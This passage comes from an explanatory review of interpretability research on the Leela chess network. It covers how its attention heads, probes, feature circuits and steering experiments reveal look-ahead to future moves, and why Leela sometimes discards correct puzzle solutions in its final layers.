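But in nearly 90% of puzzles the fall was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 cannot be the only route. Disabling the head lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49 on average, which is about as important as the head's effect on the policy, according to the paper. Patching the third move's target square lowered them by 1.88. The two interventions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that other heads carry much of the information. Jenner's team expected this and did not try to trace the other routes.

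### Heads that follow the way pieces move

To look one move further, the network must also work out what a piece could do from its new square, such as which squares a rook would attack from h4. Some attention heads seem suited to this. By inspecting attention weights in random positions, the researchers identified 22 heads whose weights concentrate on squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These "piece movement heads" make up more than a fifth of the network's heads and occur throughout its 15 layers. At most a handful of heads follow queen moves, perhaps because the network can combine the rook and bishop heads.

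The Leela developers had observed the same kind of head in BT4, a later and larger network, where most heads correspond to the moves of a particular piece. They also found a head that marks which enemy pieces can reach a square, but in one position it mistakenly gave weight to a knight on d4 as if it could move to f6, which is a bishop's move away. The developers suspect that, because a black bishop and a black knight could both reach f6, the head takes a shortcut and picks out knights and bishops at any plausible distance without matching each piece to its own way of moving. Heads of this kind can therefore contribute to a calculation without simulating the game exactly.

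Jenner and colleagues tested whether the heads help to evaluate future moves. They took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and zeroed every weight that carries information out of that move's target square, except to the square the piece moves from. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking the flow out of h4, except to d4, in all 29 rook heads. The network could then still consider the rook's move to h4, but the rook heads could not pass on what the rook would attack from there.

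The knight puzzle only illustrates the method, because its line ends in checkmate on the third move. The researchers ran the actual test on puzzles with longer lines, where the third move still has consequences to work out. In 60% of these, cutting the flow lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Cutting the flow out of a random square, or in the heads for other types of piece, had little effect.

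The second control indicates that the damage depends on which piece will stand on the third move's target square two moves later. If the square mattered only because it was in a busy part of the board, cutting the flow in bishop or knight heads should also do damage. The square may even be empty on the current board, as h4 must be for a quiet rook move. The effect is also far more widespread than that of the single weight in L12H12, although this intervention removes many more weights, about 1,800 for a rook. The researchers caution that these heads probably also serve many simpler purposes, such as registering which pieces currently attack each other.

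### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that the third move's target square is important, but not that the network marks it as the place where the next piece will land. To test that, the researchers trained a probe modelled on L12H12. An attention head computes its weight for two squares by comparing their activations, and the probe does the same with matrices of its own:

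Pr(*t*<sub>3</sub> = *y* | *t*<sub>1</sub>) = softmax<sub>*y*</sub>( (*U* *h*<sub>*y*</sub>) · (*V* *h*<sub>*t*<sub>1</sub></sub>) + *c* )

In this formula, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> are the target squares of the first and third moves, *h*<sub>*y*</sub> is the list of 768 activations on square *y* after a chosen layer, and *c* is a learned constant. The matrices *U* and *V* each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares separately.

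In the example, the probe starts from g6, which the experimenter can read from Leela's policy output. It reduces the activations on g6 to 32 numbers, does the same for each of the 64 squares, and scores each square by how well its numbers match those of g6. The probe succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. A second, separately trained probe of the same form then predicts the third move's source square from its target square.

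The team trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy for the target square mostly rose across layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Accuracy was 15% for the copy of Leela with random weights, while guessing among 64 squares would give under 2%. The probe can therefore extract a little information from the board alone, but most of its accuracy depends on what Leela learned in training.

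However, the random copy is a fairly weak baseline. A trained chess network also computes which squares each piece attacks and how exposed the king is, and this information would help a probe compute a good follow-up move even if the network had not computed one. With about 49,000 parameters, the probe has some capacity to do this. A trained network that plays poorly, such as Little Demon 2, would have been a stricter baseline, though its different architecture would have complicated the test. Jenner told Filan that with only the probe, he would have found the result suggestive but hard to interpret. The probe's main value is that it identifies the future square explicitly and finds the information in the same part of the network as the interventions did.

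### The same puzzle in a newer network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar result by a method that does not assume in advance which squares matter. They studied BT4 and trained a simplified substitute for each part of every layer. Each substitute can use 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". They mapped the computation behind a chosen move by removing features one at a time and measuring how the probability of a move and the strength of later features changed.

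In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4, the method showed that a cluster of features for rook attacks was active on h4 and that features in the last layer carried this information back to g6. The map also included the black pawn on h7, which guards g6. In another position, where the player to move had to stop a mate on h7, one feature represented a knight's ability to defend that square, and a second carried this information to the square the knight had to move to.

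BT4 differs from the T82 network in size and in the layer where the information arrives, so the agreement suggests that the route from future square to present square is not specific to one network. However, the evidence consists of a few worked examples, and the substitutes only approximate the original layers. Lin and colleagues have broader evidence for the assumption that led Jenner's team to look at target squares. Across 1,000 random positions, the features that influence a move become increasingly concentrated on its source and target squares, and by the last layer nearly all of their influence is there.

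### How much the puzzles can show

All of Jenner's averages come from the 2.5% of puzzles that passed the filter, and puzzles are unusual positions. Jenner reported that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and noted that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead during a game.

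The filter alone does not create the effects. As Sandmann and colleagues point out, it selects positions by how well two networks play them, without checking whether any look-ahead mechanism is present. A network that solved the puzzles in some other way would have passed the filter equally well and could then have failed the tests. Jenner told Filan that even after filtering, a number of positions showed no effect. The team looked at some of these and could usually find a reason, but Jenner accepted that such after-the-fact explanations might not persuade others.

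The filter also changed the mixture of tactics. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, as when the knight goes to g6 and the pawn takes it there. The increase is probably due to sacrifices, which a weak network tends to miss because they give away material immediately.

White's knight and Black's pawn then both land on g6. To separate the square's two roles, the researchers repeated every experiment on the 17% of puzzles where the two moves land on different squares. The effects were generally much weaker there, but most kept the same pattern. In L12H12, however, zeroing the weight from the third move's target to the first's did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together, so the head may be doing something else in these puzzles. A link from the third move's target to the second's had an even smaller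 effect. The broader claim about the third move's target square therefore holds beyond sacrifices and similar captures, but the claim about L12H12 is well supported only for those cases.

### The opponent's missing reply

Jenner's team found no sign that the second move's squares were especially important, although one would expect a program that plays through the line to represent that move as well. In the knight puzzle, the second move is Black's capture of the knight, and the mate depends on it because the black pawn on h7 stands between h4 and the king until it makes the capture. This puzzle can't show whether the second move's target matters in its own right, because the capture lands on g6, which is important anyway. But in the puzzles where the target squares differ, the second move's target did not stand out either.

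The team offers two possible reasons. The reply is obvious in these puzzles by design, so the network may need to store little about it. Removing the opponent's best reply also may not make the first move look any worse. If a patch removed the information that Black can take the knight, the knight move would, if anything, seem safer, so its log odds would not be expected to fall. The experiments measure only falls in the log odds of the correct move, so they could easily miss a reply that the network does represent.

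Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence. The experiments show that the network uses information about its own later move, but not that it works through the moves in order. It could have learned that a rook arriving on h4 is decisive in this kind of position, without working out the capture. A reader of Jenner's post argued that a memorised pattern spanning several moves would also make h4 important.

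### One line of play

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares several, "what one might call *search*". The filter makes such a comparison hard to observe, because each puzzle has one winning move and, in most cases, one sensible reply. Jenner strongly suspects that the network does sometimes compare lines, but he also described an alternative in which it might follow one promising continuation and, if that turned out badly, choose a move that looked safe by general rules. A network that did only this would pass every test described here. To find out whether Leela does more, researchers need positions with more than one good continuation and lines that run beyond the third move, which Cruz studied next.

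## How far ahead Leela looks and whether it compares lines of play

Jenner's team followed one line of play and stopped at the third move. Cruz extended their experiments on the same Leela network to longer lines and to positions with two good continuations. The results show look-ahead to the fifth move and weak signs of it at the seventh. Future moves on two different lines can also affect the network's choice between them, but it is less clear that the network compares the lines. The best further evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who traced the computation behind rival moves in the newer BT4 network.

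### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

The earlier effects were strongest in puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square. Cruz therefore sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each puzzle's label has one digit per move, and moves that land on the same square get the same digit. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6, and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In an 11223 puzzle, the first two moves share a square, the next two share another, and the fifth lands on a third.

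When the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, as in 112, it captures the piece the player moved. When the third move lands on the same square as the reply, as in 122, the player captures the piece that replied.

Cruz found that patching the third move's target square did the most damage in 112 puzzles, less in 123 and least in 122. In 122 puzzles, the third move is a capture on the square where the opponent has just moved. Such a capture may be easy to choose by simple rules, which would explain why information about it matters less. Patching the fifth move's target square gave the same order when puzzles were compared by the arrangement of their third, fourth and fifth moves. It did more damage in 11112 puzzles, for example, than in 11123, and more in 11123 than in 11122. For the seventh move, the order held only in part.

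### The fifth and seventh moves

Puzzles with seven-move lines are rarer, so Cruz relaxed the filter. It now allowed puzzles where the weak network assigned the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer required the network to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply. The seventh move had to land on a square that none of the player's earlier moves used, because patching a shared square would disturb two moves at once. Cruz analysed only patterns with at least 50 puzzles.

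In 1123456 puzzles, patching the seventh move's target square had a small but measurable effect on the first move. A probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, and probe accuracy fell steadily for moves further ahead. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably at the limit of the network's look-ahead. The seventh move is the player's own fourth, so looking that far ahead would still be a long calculation for a single forward pass.

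Patching had given no sign that the opponent's moves were important, but in 12345 puzzles the probes could predict both sides' target squares from Leela's activations with high accuracy, usually best after layer 13. The activations therefore contain information about the opponent's replies, although a probe cannot show that the network uses it. The probes on the random network did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones, so some of this information is easy to get from the board.

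The opponent's fourth move was harder to read than the player's fifth, an exception to the steady decline. Cruz suggests that the network represents the opponent's moves less directly. Another possible explanation is that the filter selects for an obvious reply at the second move but not at the fourth, where a losing side may have several equally bad options.

Measuring playing accuracy leads to a different conclusion about how far ahead Leela looks. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested BT4 on forced-checkmate puzzles, using one forward pass for each of the player's moves. Chess players count only the winner's moves in a mate, but here both sides' moves count, so a mate in five takes nine moves.

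| Forced mate | Length in moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Mate in 2 | 3 | 98.8% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 92.6% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 77.2% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 58.0% |

A correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four. If the remaining position were as hard as an average mate in four, these figures would mean that BT4 finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). That is high for a nine-move line, given that Cruz found only faint traces of the seventh move in the older network. BT4 is larger and may look further ahead. But solving a nine-move puzzle is weak evidence of looking nine moves ahead, because a network can choose the right first move without representing the end of the line. For example, it could choose a check that drives the king into the open because such checks usually win.

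### Different heads for different patterns

In the knight puzzle, the attention head L12H12 carries information from h4, the target of the third move, to g6, the target of the first. Cruz found that the head also carries information from later moves. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's target to the third's and directly to the first's. In a few seven-move patterns, it carries a small amount from the seventh move's target to the first's.

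Cruz proposes that the head L12H12 responds mainly when two moves land on one square and the player's next move lands on another, wherever in the line this happens. If it happens twice, the later case usually takes precedence. The rule has exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where it predicts that the head will mostly carry information from the fifth move, but the head mostly carries information from the third.

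The same head works at several distances, which suggests something more general than a stored trick for third moves. But the direct connection from the fifth move to the first is unlike a search program, which passes results back one move at a time. L12H12 could not pass results back this way alone, because a head acts in only one layer. If it brings information to the third move's square, a head in a later layer would have to carry it on to the first. L13H3 is a candidate, since it carries information from the third move to the first in some five-move puzzles, including 11223. However, Cruz ablated each head separately, so the results do not show whether the two work in sequence.

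Another head, L12H17, matters in longer lines that begin with a capture of the piece just moved. It matters most when the fifth move returns to the square of the first, as in 11231, where the network relies on it more than on L12H12. It has little effect in three-move puzzles.

Of the two main heads, L12H12 is more important when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 when it does not. A general search procedure would treat both kinds of line the same way, apart from the value it gave the final position. Leela's look-ahead seems more like a set of mechanisms that training fitted to common kinds of tactics, although each mechanism still uses information about particular future moves.

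### Positions with two good continuations

To find out whether the network follows more than one line, Cruz needed puzzles in which it was undecided between two first moves. The starting point was the full Lichess collection of 4,062,423 puzzles. The main conditions were:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%;
- after either one, it gives at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single third move;
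- the two first moves and two third moves land on four different squares;
- the correct line is one of the two and does not end in checkmate.

About 600 puzzles met all the conditions. Cruz excluded mates because the network seems to process them differently. The altered boards used for patching also had to make both first moves less attractive, so that a patch would not favour one line from the start.

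A and B are the two lines of play. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, as expected, because the policy head computes B's score partly from that square. More interestingly, patching the target square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and the reverse was also true. The effect was clearest in patterns to which L12H12 responds strongly. For the pattern 123 in one line and 425 in the other, where the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both, the result is based on 71 puzzles.

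So the network uses information about a later move on each of two lines within one forward pass. The earlier finding did not show this, because it was also compatible with a network that looks ahead only along its preferred line. However, the sample is small, and in half to two-thirds of the puzzles Leela still noticeably favoured one of the two first moves.

The result does not show that the network compares the lines before the policy head. The policy head turns raw scores into probabilities that must add up to 1. If A and B have raw scores *a* and *b*, and all other moves have negligible probability, then

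log odds of A = ln(e<sup>*a*</sup> / e<sup>*b*</sup>) = *a* − *b*

Suppose both moves start at 50% and a patch lowers B's score, *b*, by 0.5. A's log odds rise by 0.5 and its probability rises to 62%, even though its own score hasn't changed. Separate calculations for each move would therefore produce the same pattern that Cruz observed. To establish that the layers compare the two lines, an experimenter would have to show that damaging line B changes A's raw score or the amount of computation that goes into A.

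The behaviour of L12H12 is consistent with Leela calculating each line separately. When both lines had the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the head moved information from the third move to the first within each line, but moved little between lines. Cruz found some movement between lines only in hand-composed positions where two different first moves each led to mate. Leela did not always choose one of the mating moves in these positions. The Lichess collection seems to contain no such puzzles with the 112 pattern, so they may have been rare in Leela's training.

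The value head could provide better evidence, because it evaluates the whole position rather than dividing probability between moves. The informal trial that Jenner described to Filan suggested that this evaluation follows the better of two lines. But both lines ended in very similar ways, so the network might have represented a single checkmate with two ways to reach it.

### Tracing the computation behind a move

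Patching a square disturbs everything the network stores there. Lin and colleagues worked with smaller units in BT4, whose strength gives their paper its phrase "grandmaster-level". (The network won all five games against a member of the team rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call such networks master-level, because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls where a grandmaster claim would have to be settled.)

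Each layer of BT4 has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. For every feed-forward part, Lin's team trained a substitute called a transcoder. It takes the activations *x* on a square and computes

*z* = Top-30(*W*<sub>E</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>E</sub>)

output ≈ *W*<sub>D</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>D</sub>

The list *z* has one entry for each of the 16,384 features, and the Top-30 step sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The matrices *W*<sub>E</sub> and *W*<sub>D</sub> and the constants *b*<sub>E</sub> and *b*<sub>D</sub> come from training the substitute to match the original. A similar substitute replaces the attention part. Each of its features carries a single number between squares, so the researchers can see where the information came from.

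Researchers checked what some features respond to by writing a rule for each and testing it on many positions. One feature was active on enemy knights and nowhere else. The rules for tactical features fitted less well. For a feature that appears to mark checkmate threats by the enemy queen, the rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held.

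To trace a move, the researchers subtract features from BT4's activations one at a time. They keep the features that most affect the move's probability (200 in their main example) and link two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. They call the linked features a reasoning pathway, and each candidate move has its own.

The effects in a pathway are real effects on BT4, because the original network runs after each subtraction. It is harder to judge what a pathway leaves out. The substitutes' average error is below 30% of the size of the original output in every layer, but the map would not show a computation that depends on the part of the output that the substitutes fail to reproduce.

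In one complicated middlegame position, BT4 gave its highest probability, 42.7%, to a knight sacrifice that the strongest player on Lin's team might have missed. The team interprets the pathway as including a later queen move that threatens mate and a plausible reply by the opponent's queen. If this interpretation is right, the pathway contains evidence of the opponent's replies that Jenner's patching could not find. However, this is a single example, and the researchers chose the descriptions themselves.

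### The mate on h7

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move. White's queen on h3 captures a pawn on h7, and the black king can't recapture because a bishop on d3 protects the queen. Black's rook on f7 can't capture the queen either, because a black knight on g7 blocks its path. BT4 gives the mate 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7 with check and slightly more than the 26.1% it gives a queen capture on d7.

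The pathway for the mate includes three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry the bishop's control of h7 from d3. Blocking the flow from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%. When the researchers subtracted twice each feature's normal contribution, the probability fell to 0.7%. The subtraction pushes the activations past zero in the opposite direction, so the first result is a better guide to how much the network depends on these features. That result also suggests that other components carry the bishop's influence.

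Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7. When the researchers copied it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate dropped to 9.32%. Features for a queen attack on h7 became weaker or disappeared. This intervention adds specific false information, unlike removing a feature, and the network's output changes in the direction expected if the rook did defend h7.

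White's own pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but it has a large effect on the choice of move. Lin's team tried removing the pawn from the board, and also left it in place while removing the feature that detects it:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature on g2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
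| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The pawn protects White's queen and shields the king. Lin and colleagues argue that the network overrates these defensive facts, which makes it less sensitive to the immediate win. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature that is stronger when the queen has protection. It also shifted a feature for threats against the king from g2 to g7. (Sandmann and colleagues found a broader preference for safe moves in the late layers of the older Leela network.)

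The steps the team traced account for only a small part of the change. Steering the queen-protection feature directly raised the probability of the mate by 3.62%, and copying the threat feature to g7 lowered the pawn capture from 35.78% to 32.58%. Both effects are much smaller than the jump from 28.8% to 91.7%. The first step also implies that both queen moves should become more likely once the queen seems unprotected, but the probability of the capture on d7 fell almost to zero.

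Without the pawn on g2, the raw score of the mate rose from 2.04 to 3.59, while the pawn capture fell from 2.26 to −2.29 and the capture on d7 from 1.95 to −1.42. The mate became the clear favourite largely because the scores of competing moves fell. A search program would give the checkmate the highest possible value with or without the pawn, whereas BT4 seems to have scored it as one attractive move among several.

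### How separate the pathways are

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the two most probable moves across many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that the two sets share by the number in either set. This is the overlap:

*O* = |*V*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *V*<sub>2</sub>| / |*V*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *V*<sub>2</sub>|

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features, out of 100 per move |
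|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident: the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Undecided: the top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The two moves share more features than chance would produce, but most of the influential features belong to only one of them. The researchers also measured how much a later feature changes when they remove an earlier one. Cohesion is the average relative change when both features belong to the same move's pathway, and coupling is the average when they belong to different moves' pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

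However, confident positions are a poor test of whether Leela compares lines of play. If the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%, so there is little left to decide. Undecided positions are a better test, and their overlap is about five times as high. This may mean that close choices involve more shared computation, or only that two plausible moves tend to depend on the same features of the board.

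The policy head that Monroe and colleagues describe also separates the pathways, because moves with different squares need their information in different places by the last layer. Pathways overlap more for moves from the same square, which fits this explanation. Some separation would therefore appear even in a network that scored every move by simple rules and never looked ahead. The measures show that Leela scores moves in parallel, but not that the scoring includes future moves. The evidence for that comes mainly from Cruz's patching and a few traced examples.

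Low coupling between lines is also mixed evidence for search. It shows that the network can work on several candidates at once, as a search with limited depth would need to. But if the network compared lines, they should affect each other at some point, and they hardly do in positions where the network is confident.

### Is parallel scoring a form of search?

Leela looks ahead along more than one line of play in at least some positions. This counts as internal search only if Leela also evaluates and compares those lines. It does rank its candidate moves, but the final conversion of scores to probabilities is enough to explain the ranking, and any network that chooses among moves ranks them. On present evidence, "parallel look-ahead" is a more accurate name than "search".

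The evidence does not yet show a tree, in which a single move leads to several replies and each reply has its own continuations. Cruz excluded such forks by requiring one likely reply and one likely third move on each line. The closest case is a group of ten puzzles in which the same first two moves allow two different mates. In the clearest of these, L12H12 carried information from both mating squares to the first move, though its contribution was fairly small. This fork is in the player's own choices, but forks in the opponent's choices matter more because a sacrifice is sound only if it works against every reply. A direct test would use a sacrifice that wins against one reply and fails against another. If the network represents both replies, removing its information about the reply that refutes the sacrifice should make the sacrifice more likely.

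Nobody has shown that Leela backs up values either. A search program evaluates the position at the end of each line and passes the values back to the current position, taking the best value for the player on the player's turns and the worst on the opponent's. L12H12 carries information from later moves to earlier ones, but the experiments don't show that this information is an evaluation. The result of Jenner's informal trial is consistent with taking the best of the player's options. There is no comparable result for the opponent's turns, and the mate on h7 shows that even a certain win one move away doesn't always dominate the scores.

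The network also applies the same 15 layers to every position, whether it is a mate in one or a mate in five. A fixed amount of computation does not rule out search, since AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move of its training games. But when a candidate move does badly in AlphaZero's search, later simulations go to other moves. To find an equivalent in Leela, researchers would need to show that a poor result for one line in the middle layers changes which lines the later layers work on.

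## Positions where Leela works out the right move but plays another

In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first in Leela's middle layers, but another move overtakes it before the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of these puzzles and found that look-ahead still operates in most of them. This extends the earlier evidence from Jenner and colleagues, who studied only puzzles that Leela solves, where any look-ahead agrees with the move the network chooses.

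### Reading a move from every layer

Each layer adds its results to a running total, and the policy head normally reads only the total after the last layer. An experimenter can instead give it the total from an earlier layer and see which moves it would choose. This method is called the logit lens, and a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020. For Leela, it produces a probability for every legal move at the input and after each of the 15 layers. The researchers number the layers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

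Leela's use of layer normalisation makes this hard. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of activations, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned scales and adds learned constants (biases). Most recent language models normalise only the copy of the running total that enters each part of a layer. Leela normalises the running total itself, twice per layer:

*h*′ = LayerNorm(α*h* + Attention(*h*))

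*h*<sub>next</sub> = LayerNorm(α*h*′ + FeedForward(*h*′))

Here *h* is the running total and α is a constant of about 2.34 that stabilises training. Activations taken after layer 8 must go through 12 more normalisations before they are in the form that the policy head takes as input.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore pass the activations through the remaining layers, but set the output of every attention and feed-forward part in them to zero. They keep the normalisations and their learned scales, recompute the means and standard deviations, and remove the biases. The later layers then rescale the activations without adding anything to them. Keeping the biases changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

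*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that middle layers may organise information differently from the last one, in which case the lens shows only roughly what those layers have computed. Other researchers have trained decoders to translate between layers, but these learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

To measure how strength grows with depth, the team entered the policy from each layer in a tournament, with 400 games between each pair of players.

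| Policy read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Output | 2268 |

Strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 11, and the last three layers account for 60% of the total gain. The rise begins at layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Some of the late gain may also come from the method, since the policy head should read activations more accurately from layers nearer the output.

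The ranking of moves changes much less smoothly from layer to layer than playing strength does. In a puzzle similar to the knight puzzle, Black's knight gives check on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h6. The knight move leads at layer 6 with 27%, but a losing queen check leads at layers 9 and 10. The rook move to h6 leads at layer 12 with 52%, and the knight move finishes at 88%. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that playing the rook move immediately has some appeal because it threatens the king. Alternatively, the activations on h6 may already represent the rook's later arrival, which the policy head scores as an immediate move when applied before the final layer.

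### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one in which the correct first move ranks first at some middle layer but not at the output. To collect them, Sandmann and colleagues started with the same roughly 900,000 Lichess puzzles as Jenner's team and used the same small network to remove easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave the correct first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela itself also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played, which excludes puzzles where Leela couldn't follow up the correct first move.

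The filter left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The team also collected 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Leela's output prefers to retreat the queen:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check | 45.7% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
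| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Most of the change happens in the last two layers. In a less dramatic case, a winning queen sacrifice finishes with 36.0%, just behind a pawn move with 36.1%. In another, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% at the output, but the rook move that replaces it leads to a position Stockfish evaluates as roughly equal.

### Whether look-ahead found the correct move

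The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that the middle layers have a crude preference for captures, checks and sacrifices. The queen capture already had a probability of 46% after the first layer, long before L12H12 could contribute, and the early layers gave high probabilities to several other captures in the same position. The solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a middle layer with this preference would rank many solutions first without any look-ahead.

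Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the three experiments from Jenner's team on the forgotten puzzles. As before, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. They counted look-ahead as present when this effect exceeded 95% of the effects of patching a random square, which it did in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.

Cutting the link in L12H12 from the third move's target square to the first move's lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, much as Jenner's team had found in solved ones. In the queen puzzle, the cut lowered the capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore still raises the probability of the correct move, but not enough to make it Leela's top choice.

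Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Part of this gap is probably because the forgotten puzzles are harder, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on them.

These results show that look-ahead is present, but not that it put the correct move first in the middle layers. To test this, the team cut the same link and read the policy at layer 13 in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at that layer. The cut removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, while cutting all 4,095 other links in the head did so in 9.8%. Cutting both the original link and the corresponding one in L13H3, a head that Cruz had identified, did so in 44.4%.

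In more than half of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first with both links cut. Sandmann and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the information can take other routes. That is reasonable, since Leela distributes it widely, but in some of the remaining puzzles a simple preference for forcing moves may have happened to be right. The evidence that Leela works out the solution and then overrides it is good for a substantial minority of the forgotten puzzles, and the claim is plausible for many of the others.

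### What Leela plays instead

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Yet when the researchers gave the value head the position after each move, it rated the one after the correct move higher in 97.0% of puzzles. In the queen puzzle, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat to c8.

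The two heads do not contradict each other, because the policy head never receives the position after the capture. On the original puzzle position, the value head misses the win too:

| Puzzles | Chance of a win, puzzle position | Chance of a win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues compared the value head's direct estimate of the chance of a win with an average over Leela's legal moves. They evaluated the position after each move and weighted the results by the policy head's probabilities. For forgotten puzzles, the average was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of that 23.0% came from the correct move, to which the policy head still gave a probability of 16.9% on average.

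If Leela searched internally and backed up the value of the best line, its estimate for a forgotten puzzle would be about 75%, because one available move leads to a position with that value. Its actual estimate is much closer to the average value of the available moves, weighted by its policy's probabilities. Some information about the winning line may still raise the estimate.

### Steering against caution

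Sandmann and colleagues think that the late layers apply a learned preference for safe play. To measure this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, which score features such as king safety and threats. For a feature *c*, they calculated how much each layer's policy would change it on average:

Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

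Here π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability of move *m* at layer ℓ. If a layer assigns 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 8. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and exposed the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

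A shift in preferences could accompany the loss of correct moves without causing it. The team therefore changed the preferences directly, by steering. For each feature and layer, they calculated the average gradient of the output's preference Δ*c* with respect to the activations. This is the direction in which a small change raises the preference fastest. They scaled it to length 1, called it *v*, and added a multiple of it to the activations on all 64 squares:

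*h*′ = *h* + α × (average length of *h*) × *v*

In this formula α is the steering strength, not the constant in Leela's normalisation. A negative value lowers the preference. The best setting used the layer 13 feature for reducing the opponent's threats, with a strength of −0.5. This is a large intervention, since it changes the activations by half their average length.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had missed before, but failed 129 it had solved. The same steering recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Steering along random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less.

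However, steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than restore solutions that the last layer discarded. Since most puzzle solutions are forcing moves, steering could work simply by making captures and checks more likely.

The team checked how well each Stockfish feature distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that distinguish them better tended to steer better, but the correlation was moderate. Three of the four safety-related features, including the one in the best setting, steered better than this correlation predicted. So the preference for forcing moves probably accounts for only part of the benefit.

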